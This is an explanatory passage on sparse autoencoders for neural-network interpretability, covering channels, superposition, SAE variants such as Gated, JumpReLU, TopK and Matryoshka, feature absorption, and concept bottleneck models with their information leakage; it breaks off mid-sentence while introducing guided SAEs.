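# Sparse concept representations in neural networks and the channels each concept reads from and writes to

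## Background: channels, activations and concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the long lists of numbers that a larger network produces as it turns an input into an answer. People can't interpret these lists directly. The sparse autoencoder rewrites each one as a short list of active concepts, such as "there is fur in this image" or "this sentence is in French". Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, use these descriptions to find out what a network represents and which of its parts represent it.

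### Activations and channels

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activation, written $x$ or $h$. The activation changes with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A channel is one coordinate of the activation, and what it corresponds to depends on the kind of network.

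In a convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers, a layer slides a set of small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers that record how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. This grid, called a feature map, is one channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a study of the image classifier GoogLeNet, defines a neuron as the single number at position $(x, y)$ in map $z$, and a channel as all the numbers in map $z$. By these definitions, a layer with 512 maps of 14 by 14 positions has 512 channels and 100,352 neurons.

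Transformers, the design behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector passes through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts take input from the stream and add their output back to it. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) sorts a block's weight matrices by whether they read from the stream or write to it. Attention reads through its query, key and value matrices and writes through its output matrix. The MLP reads through its gate and up matrices and writes through its down matrix. A residual-stream channel is one coordinate of the vector. Because blocks only add to the vector, coordinate 300 is the same channel throughout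 the network.

The MLP contains another set of channels. In the basic version described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), an input matrix reads from the stream, a nonlinear function acts on each resulting number separately, and an output matrix turns those numbers back into a vector of the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the neuron activations, and each neuron is a channel. An MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, has 6,400 neurons in each MLP and 1,600 coordinates in its stream.

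Vision transformers invite a confusion. They cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, so the activation is a table with one row per patch and one column per channel. A patch is a place in the picture. A channel is a coordinate that every patch has. A heat map over the image, with the dog's head glowing, shows at which patches a concept is active and leaves open which channels carry it. (Even the link between a row and a place is loose after the first block, since attention has by then mixed in information from other patches.)

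### Concepts as directions

A concept is a property of the input that a description tracks, whether people named it in advance or it emerged from training. It would be most convenient if each concept had its own channel. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another only for a left-facing curve, and another only for a dog's snout. Some neurons in real vision models come close to this, but the paper reports that such neurons are rare in language models.

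A weaker assumption has held up better, namely that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across the channels. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), for instance, moves the third channel somewhat more than the first and leaves the second where it was. If concept $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation is roughly the sum of the contributions:

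$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". A concept with its own channel is a special case in which the direction runs along one axis.

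The strengths $f_i$ can depend on the input in any way, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths. This description does not cover every concept. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a helix, and a single direction captures neither shape.

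### Why one channel answers to unrelated things

A single channel often responds most strongly to several unrelated kinds of input, and such a channel is called polysemantic. For example, a well-known neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars.

Neurons can be polysemantic simply because the concept directions don't line up with the neuron axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the smallest example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two concepts lie along the two axes of a plane, so each neuron carries one concept. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each concept has a component of about ±0.71 on each neuron, and both neurons respond to both concepts. The directions are still at right angles, no information is lost, and rotating them back restores one concept per neuron.

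Superposition means that a layer stores more concepts than it has channels. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, so any further concepts must overlap with existing ones, and reading one concept picks up traces of those that overlap with it. This interference stays low when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

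One channel can represent two concepts if the first pushes it to +1 and the second pushes it to −1. The positive part of the channel's value gives the first concept, and the positive part of its negation gives the second. This works unless both concepts are present, when they cancel and the channel is zero. If each concept appears independently in 5% of inputs, that happens in one input out of 400. Shi and colleagues show that taking the positive part, which is a nonlinear step, is essential, since a linear reading of the channel recovers only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are. Similarly, two channels can represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active, the readings for the other two are −½, which a ReLU sets to zero. When all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no method of reading can distinguish that input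 from one where none is present.

Gradient descent finds such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the model kept only the two most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. A linear model trained on the same data never did this.

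It is less clear how far this applies to large networks. The synthetic features were independent of each other, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) notes that most work on superposition has studied sparse, uncorrelated features, whereas features such as fur and whiskers tend to occur together. A polysemantic channel also doesn't prove superposition, because polysemanticity can have other causes. Besides rotation, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists accidents of training and redundant encoding under noise. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds nonlinear representations and representations that have no separate features.

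In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had worked on the earlier studies of InceptionV1, disputed the basic observation in an essay, arguing that the field had misread its evidence. In his view, the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour, which is why it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. He thinks most neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of things start with one pattern and add related ones during training. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found in a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative). Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, and that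 he now assigns one main meaning to about 70% of a random sample of 500.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and different tools, and the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading them as a like-for-like jump. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's idea of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Even if Cammarata is mostly right that neurons have one main job, dozens of them could share the same job, so a concept could still be spread across many neurons.

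### Autoencoders

If concepts are unknown directions, some method has to find them. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an intermediate code. Its encoder turns the input into the code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. Training adjusts both to reduce the difference between the input and the approximation. In an ordinary autoencoder, the code is shorter than the input, which forces the network to compress. If the code were as long as the input or longer, the network could pass the numbers through unchanged and learn nothing.

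A sparse autoencoder uses a long code, often many times longer than the activation. To prevent it from simply copying its input, only a few of the code's units, or latents, may be active for any one input. That input is the activation of the network under study, not the image or text given to that network. Bereska and colleagues describe the procedure as superposition in reverse. The original network packs many concepts into few channels, and the autoencoder spreads them out over many latents, ideally one for each concept, though the set-up doesn't guarantee this. Each latent is linked to the channels through the encoder weights that compute it and the decoder weights through which it helps rebuild the activation.

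### Which axes mean something

A basis is a set of directions such that every vector is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The channels supply the native basis, with one axis per channel. Rotating the axes gives another basis, which describes the same activations with different numbers but leaves the distances and angles between them unchanged. Whether it makes sense to ask what a single channel does therefore depends on whether anything in the network distinguishes the native axes from rotated ones. Elhage and colleagues call a basis that is distinguished in this way privileged.

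Take two linear layers in a row, with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. Rotate the numbers between them by a matrix $O$ and build the opposite rotation into the second layer. The output stays the same, as the *Primer* shows in one line:

$$x W_1 W_2 = (x W_1 O)(O^{-1} W_2)$$

So the middle channels of a linear network are arbitrary. This argument fails if there is a ReLU between the layers, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and its result depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The elementwise nonlinearity of an MLP therefore makes its neurons a privileged basis, and the same holds for the maps of a convolutional network that each pass through a ReLU separately. A privileged basis makes concepts more likely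 to align with channels, though superposition may still prevent it.

No such function acts on the residual stream. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at low numerical precision, uses this. It rotates everything that a block writes to the stream and builds the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it, so the model's output does not change. The normalisation step between blocks still works in the common variant, RMSNorm, because it divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation does not change. RMSNorm's learned scale for each coordinate must first move into a neighbouring matrix. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the token embeddings, all the layers and the output head must also share the same rotation. The older LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Output-aware Residual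 Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the remedy of rewriting the model in RMSNorm form before rotating it.

So for nearly any such language model, one can construct another that gives the same answers but has entirely different residual coordinates. The architecture doesn't require particular coordinates, but training may still favor some. De Varda and colleagues tested this on twelve language models. They matched each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another on a set of sentences, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the measurement after randomly rotating the axes, which should have made no difference if the native axes were arbitrary. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all twelve pairs of models. Similar drops appeared when they compared coordinates with human brain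 responses and with linguistic features such as grammaticality.

The best rotation found did far better than the native axes on the features and on other models, so most of the structure is not aligned with the coordinate axes. The preference for native axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. One possible cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so gives the coordinates a special role even where the architecture does not. By contrast, de Varda and colleagues cite earlier results showing that the native axes in vision networks are much closer to the best possible ones. Claims about single channels are therefore better supported in a convolutional layer than in a residual stream, where any score for a coordinate partly reflects the choice of axes.

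Explaining an activation in terms of concepts requires identifying which concepts are present in it and which channels carry each one.

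## Sparse codes: describing an activation by a few active concepts

To identify the concepts in an activation, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes one number for each concept it has learned and then rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

$x$ has one entry per channel and $z$ has one entry per latent. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ contains the read weights of latent $i$. The latent's value before the ReLU is the sum over channels of each channel's value times its read weight, plus a bias. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ contains the write weights, the amounts that latent $i$ adds to each channel per unit of the latent's value. The columns of $W_{dec}$ serve as the concept directions and the latent values as their strengths.

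Training adjusts both matrices to minimise this loss, averaged over a large set of activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm of the code, the sum of the absolute latent values, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents, the L0. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that this count is not differentiable. Gradient descent therefore can't reduce it directly, so training uses the L1 norm instead.

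Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) shows the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error for SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on the MLP of a one-layer transformer. As the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ rose from 2 to 5 to 10, the average number of active latents fell from about 100 to 39 to 20, and the normalised squared error rose from 3% to 7% to 13%. The penalty applies only to latent values, so each latent can still read from and write to every channel. Making the weights sparse requires a separate constraint.

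The loss also has a loophole. Halve the read weights and bias of a latent and double its write weights. The reconstruction stays the same and the latent's share of the penalty drops by half. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero with just as many latents active as before. Rajamanoharan and colleagues close the loophole by holding every decoder column at length 1, a practice they take from earlier work. Anthropic lets the column lengths vary and multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its column:

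$$\lambda \sum_i |z_i| \, \|W_{dec,i}\|_2$$

Halving one factor and doubling the other now changes nothing. After training, Anthropic rescales the weights so that every column has length 1, which doesn't change the reconstructions. Anyone comparing write weights between latents has to rescale them this way first, because a weight of 0.8 in one column and 0.08 in another may describe contributions of equal size.

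### Three concepts in two channels

The earlier case of three concepts in two channels, with directions 120 degrees apart, shows what such an encoder recovers and what it loses:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5, 0.866), \quad d_3 = (-0.5, -0.866)$$

These directions can serve as both the decoder columns and the encoder rows, with all biases at zero. Each latent's value is the dot product of its direction with the activation, passed through a ReLU. If only concept 2 is present, with strength 1, the activation is (−0.5, 0.866) and the dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The ReLU gives the code (0, 1, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. The same holds for the other two concepts and for any positive strength.

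Suppose that concepts 2 and 3 are both present with strength 1. The activation is (−1, 0) and the dot products are −1, 0.5 and 0.5. In the code (0, 0.5, 0.5), the right concepts are active but at half strength, and the rebuilt activation is (−0.5, 0). With unequal strengths, the weaker concept can be missing from the code. If concept 2 has strength 1 and concept 3 has strength 0.4, their dot products are 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU sets the entry for concept 3 to 0.

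Changing the encoder weights doesn't help. Latent 2 would have to equal 1 on $d_2$, on $d_1 + d_2$ and on $d_2 + d_3$. Before the ReLU its value is $w \cdot x + b$, so $w \cdot x$ would have to equal $1 - b$ on all three activations. But the three directions sum to zero, so the last two activations add up to the first, and $2(1 - b) = 1 - b$. That forces $b = 1$ and $w = 0$, so the latent would equal 1 on every input. The dictionary (the set of decoder columns) is perfect in this example, so the error comes from computing the code in a single pass.

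### Sparse coding and its descendants

SAEs derive from an older method, sparse coding. In 1996 and 1997 Olshausen and Field modelled each input as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries and fitted both the dictionary and the weights to the data. On natural images this gave codes that respond to small, wavelet-like patterns. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two methods are related. Sparse coding treats each input's code as a free variable, which an iterative algorithm adjusts to minimise the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. An SAE minimises nearly the same loss but computes the code in a single pass, through one layer of weights shared by all inputs, so it takes much less compute to run. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and separately Cunningham and colleagues, trained SAEs on the activations of language models,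 hoping to undo superposition.

Those SAEs used the L1 penalty, which grows with the value of each active latent, so training makes the values too small. This effect, called shrinkage, occurs even when the column lengths are fixed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate it with a single concept of strength 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is then $(1 - z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = 1/2$. Scaling the values back up after training only partly corrects the problem, because the penalty may also have moved the read and write directions away from their best positions.

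Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE splits the encoder into two parts. One decides whether a latent is active, the other estimates how strongly, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first. Both parts use the same read directions, but they differ in each latent's scale and bias. The first part makes its on-off decision by checking whether a number is above zero. This decision has no useful gradient, so the penalty acts on the positive part of that number, and an extra loss term trains these positive values to give a good reconstruction too. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the researchers found that Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a comparable reconstruction, but used 50% more computation per training step.

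With shared read directions, the gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU, a function that passes a value unchanged above a threshold and returns zero below it. Suppose a latent's value is 1.0 when its concept is present and 0.1 when another concept interferes. A ReLU with a bias of −0.2 removes the interference but reduces 1.0 to 0.8. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2 also removes the interference but leaves 1.0 unchanged. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes JumpReLU SAEs as learning one threshold per latent and penalising the L0 itself. Because the L0 is a count, it has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one in a narrow band around each threshold.

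TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latent values for each input, set the rest to zero and drop the penalty, so nothing pushes the surviving values down. This fixes the number of active latents in advance, but an input with few concepts gets as many latents as one with many. BatchTopK instead keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ activations, so one activation may use 5 latents and another 60 while the average stays at $k$ (*VFUSE*, 2026). In *Mind the Tail* (2026), BatchTopK SAEs trained on the image model DINOv3 with budgets of 16 and 32 averaged 16.04 and 32.12 active latents. During training, however, whether a latent is active for an input depends on the other inputs in the batch. Shi and colleagues note that a JumpReLU threshold does not have this dependence.

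By 2026 many researchers no longer had to train their own SAEs. Gemma Scope offers more than 400 for the Gemma 2 language models, and He et al. list similar collections for Llama and Qwen models. Their own JumpReLU SAEs cover the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at every layer of two Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-1.7B, the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active at once. SAEs have also spread beyond text. *VFUSE* applies them to RFD3, a model that generates protein structures.

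A common addition is Matryoshka training, which orders the latents and requires the first few hundred, say, to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first few thousand, and so on up to the full set. If $\hat{x}^{(i)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents, the error term becomes a weighted sum:

$$\sum_i w_i \, \|x - \hat{x}^{(i)}\|_2^2$$

The short prefixes can't afford a latent for every detail, so general concepts tend to settle there.

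The choice of SAE variant affects which concepts appear, and therefore which concepts can be attributed to channels. Hindupur and colleagues show that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, which suits concepts that can be separated from everything else by such a boundary. TopK latents compete with each other, so the region where one is active depends on angles, and fixing $k$ amounts to assuming that all concepts need the same number of dimensions. In their experiments, SAEs missed concepts that violated these assumptions.

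### Different seeds, different latents

SAEs with the same architecture and training data still learn different sets of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then paired each latent of one SAE with exactly one latent of another to maximize the average cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling them to length 1), once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both.

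Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on an MLP of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies found that small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents.

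Unshared latents can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite well where the latent would fire (a score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72). Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a definitive list of a model's concepts.

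*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates the probability that a latent similar to a given one reappears in an independent training run. It finds that the stable latents carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and the model's predictions. This is a good reason to train several SAEs and attribute only the latents that recur across them.

Recurrence in this sense is a loose requirement for channel attribution, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The write directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) would count as a match, although one latent writes to a single channel and the other writes equally to two. Channel attribution therefore also requires comparing the channel weights across seeds.

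### General latents with gaps

A latent may also appear to track a concept but fail to fire on some instances of it. In the standard example, a latent that fires on words starting with S does not fire on "short", because a more specific latent for "short" fires instead. This is called feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty favors it.

Suppose that the first of two channels carries "animal" and the second carries "elephant". A cat gives the activation (1, 0), and an elephant, which is also an animal, gives (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent per channel codes the elephant as (1, 1), which has an L1 norm of 2. Now suppose instead that the first latent reads with weights (1, −1) and still writes to the first channel, while the second reads with weights (0, 1.41) and writes in the direction (0.71, 0.71). The cat's code is still (1, 0), but the elephant's becomes (0, 1.41), from which the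 decoder still rebuilds (1, 1) exactly. The change reduces the L1 norm of the elephant's code from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active latents from two to one, so it lowers both L1 and L0 penalties.

The first latent now stands for animals other than elephants. Its read weights include a negative link to the elephant channel, and the elephant latent's write weights include the animal channel. Both links come from keeping the number of active latents small, because in the network itself the first channel carries "animal" whether or not an elephant is present. This can't be detected from reconstruction error, which is zero when the reconstruction is perfect.

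SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, measures absorption by finding the latent most responsible for a concept, such as a first letter, and checking where it fails to fire. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), other latents take over 3 of 10 cases, so the raw absorption is 30%. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) allows a more direct check with synthetic activations, which it builds from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and scores each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature. A latent with absorption gaps can have high precision (it is right when it fires) but low recall (it misses many cases), and people who judge it by its strongest examples see only the precision.

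Matryoshka training counteracts absorption because the early latents must reconstruct elephant activations without the later ones. Shi and colleagues report that absorption in SAEBench gets worse as dictionaries grow, except in Matryoshka SAEs. But that result concerns first-letter concepts, and Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other SAEs in experiments on board games, where the ground truth is known.

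Sparsity can also push the other way and erase the specific concepts. *HiPACE* (2026) compares a code that uses only a shared family direction, such as "fruit", with one that keeps the separate parts for apples, bananas and pears. With $k$ specific concepts active, each adding a part of size $\alpha$, the two codes cost the same when

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

The formula follows if dropping the specific parts adds $\alpha^2 k$ to the squared error and removes $k - 1$ penalties of size $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above $\alpha^2 k/(k - 1)$, using the shared direction alone gives a lower total loss. For two active concepts with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is $\lambda = 0.5$.

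In larger dictionaries, several narrower latents may replace the latent for a broad concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. To identify which channels carry "punctuation", one then has to decide which latents to include and pool their weights.

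### Concepts that curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts that form curved, low-dimensional shapes called manifolds, such as the circle of weekdays. They find manifolds for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation smoothly from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

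An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and their values give the position on it. In tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the manifold, such as the weekend on a manifold of days of the week. On 128-dimensional synthetic data with known manifolds, SAEs with 512 latents captured manifolds best when about four latents were active. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when fewer were active, and many redundant latents fired for the same point when more were active. Real SAEs mostly gave an untidy mixture of capture and tiling that Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

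Manifolds may explain part of the seed problem. In the earlier example, the two channels could carry one circular concept instead of three separate ones. Latent values can't be negative, so two latents cover only a wedge of the plane, while the example's three directions, 120 degrees apart, cover all of it. The same directions rotated by 90 degrees cover it equally well, and the data gives no reason to prefer either set. But the first latent writes only to channel 1 before the rotation and only to channel 2 after it. Two seeds could produce these two dictionaries, and the first latent would then be attributed to a different channel in each.

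The group as a whole is more stable. The squares of the three write weights add up to 1.5 on each channel both before the rotation (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 and 0 + 0.75 + 0.75) and after it. For a concept of this kind, attribution is meaningful at the level of the group. Bhalla and colleagues look for such groups by checking which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other. They warn that latents with mixed roles make this method unreliable, though they consider it the best option for now.

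### Searching for the code

One remedy for errors caused by a single encoder pass is to return to sparse coding and search for each input's code. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks the best-fitting dictionary entry, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what remains. On the activation (−1, 0) from the three-concept example, concepts 2 and 3 tie at 0.5. Choosing concept 2 and subtracting its contribution leaves (−0.75, −0.433), on which concept 3 scores 0.75. After four steps, the totals for concepts 2 and 3 are 0.875 and 0.94, and with more steps both converge to the correct value of 1.

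The method used to find codes also affects which dictionary is learned. Single-pass recovery is only guaranteed when the dictionary entries are close to perpendicular, and Costa and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs therefore tend to learn such entries even when the real concepts overlap. On images of handwritten digits, their matching-pursuit SAE learned entries that were more similar to one another than those of ordinary SAEs, but the entries it combined for any one image were less similar.

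In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested directly how much the encoder loses. On synthetic data with 3,072 known concepts, they kept the dictionary of a trained ReLU SAE and recomputed each code by search. The correlation between the codes and the true concept strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 concepts, the SAE had not learned the right dictionary, and recomputing the codes hardly helped.

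Their method, ConSDL, therefore uses the search throughout training. It finds the active entries with an L1 penalty, then refits their values without the penalty to undo shrinkage. It also discourages entries that fire together from pointing in similar directions. Averaged over two image models and two language models, decoder directions from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. The gains were larger for the latent values, at 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the best. All four models have activations of just 768 dimensions, and the search takes more compute than a single pass, so it is unclear whether the gains carry over to large models. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove correctness, though the two were closely correlated on the synthetic data.

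The concepts also differed. A ReLU SAE on the image model CLIP had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five related entries, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. An attribution for "beer bottle" would be one set of channel weights in the SAE and several in ConSDL.

Attribution is also harder for codes found by search, because there is no encoder and so no fixed set of read weights. In the three-concept example, the best value for concept 2 is $-0.5x_1 + 0.866x_2$ when it is the only active concept, and $-x_1 + 0.577x_2$ when concept 3 is active too. Its write weights are the same in both cases, but the channel the concept's value depends on most changes from the second to the first.

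## Concepts named in advance and concepts found by the autoencoder

The latents in a trained dictionary have no names, so claiming that "beard" uses certain channels first requires a latent that stands for beards. One way to get one is to fix a list of concepts in advance and use labelled examples to tie one latent to each concept. The other is to let training find the latents, then name each one based on what activates it.

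### Concepts fixed before training

Using labels is the older idea. *On Nonparametric Guidance for Learning Autoencoder Representations* (2011) traces it to Bengio and colleagues, who added label prediction to the training of autoencoders in 2007. The best-known version has no autoencoder at all. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resize one layer of a classifier so that it has exactly one neuron per concept. They train each neuron to match its concept's label, and the rest of the network sees only those neurons. If $g$ turns the input into concept values and $f$ turns those into an answer, joint training minimises

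$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $c_j$ is the label for concept $j$. The two parts can also learn separately, with $f$ trained on the true labels.

One of their tasks was to identify 200 bird species from photographs with labels for 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The joint model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. It got 3.1% of attributes wrong, compared with 9.3% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained on the ordinary network's neurons. So the labels did more than name attributes that an ordinary network already represents in an easily readable form.

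At the bottleneck layer, channel attribution looks trivial because each concept has its own channel. Having separate channels also lets people intervene on a concept directly. In a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, a radiologist who sees a bone spur that the model missed can correct the bone-spur neuron's value, and the later layers then recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues stress that this shows how the model uses its own concept value, not how bone spurs affect knees.

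One number per concept is too little when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, therefore compute two vectors for each concept, $\hat c_i^+$ for when it is present and $\hat c_i^-$ for when it is absent. The model passes on a mixture weighted by the predicted probability $\hat p_i$:

$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\, \hat c_i^+ + (1 - \hat p_i)\, \hat c_i^-$$

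If the model predicts 0.1, an expert who knows that the concept is present can set $\hat p_i$ to 1, which replaces the mixture with $\hat c_i^+$. Training applies such corrections at random so that the model's last layer learns to respond to them. Each concept now occupies a block of channels. Because the model computes both vectors from each input, the block can also carry details that the labels don't cover.

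### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's channels carry information that doesn't belong to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" concept, which helps it predict "male". Accuracy on the concept won't necessarily reveal this. Suppose everyone in a dataset is young, half play for one team and half for another, and the neuron outputs 0.95 for the first team and 0.85 for the second. Every output rounds to 1, which is the correct label. The label is the same for everyone, so it carries no information about the team, but the neuron's exact output carries one bit. Rounding the output before passing it on would stop this particular leak.

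The usual measures compare mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the amount that knowing one variable reveals about another. If $C_i$ is the true label of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the answer, then the concept leaks information about the task when

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

A concept can also leak information about another concept, when $\hat C_i$ reveals more about that other concept than $C_i$ does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns such differences into scores, which *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed for several models on a single training seed. The task score was 0.052 for a plain bottleneck and 0.098 for concept embeddings. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a score near zero can mean either that the concepts leak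 little or that the model ignores them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested its own measure mostly on synthetic data and found that the measure's stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against the view, usual in this literature, that leakage is a defect to remove, because real concept lists nearly always lack something the task requires. On the bird task with only 22 labelled attributes, a bottleneck trained on the true labels reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 extra unlabelled neurons beside the 22 labelled ones reached 73.3% and predicted the attributes about equally well. The larger model's training penalised the mistakes it made when given the true attribute values, which made its last layer rely on the labelled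 neurons.

For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five neurons with the largest weights in that last layer. The leaky model and the strict one shared 4.31 of the five on average, nearly as many as two strict models trained from different seeds (4.45). Without the extra penalty, the overlap was 2.01. So other channels may carry unlabelled information without displacing a concept from its own channel, provided that training keeps the concept's information there. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this condition localization and likens it to the goal of one concept per latent in SAEs.

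### Labelled latents in a sparse autoencoder

A bottleneck model's labels shape the network under study. An SAE describes a network whose weights stay frozen, so labels can change only the description. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve one latent for each of $c$ labelled concepts and leave the others free. Their guided SAE minimises

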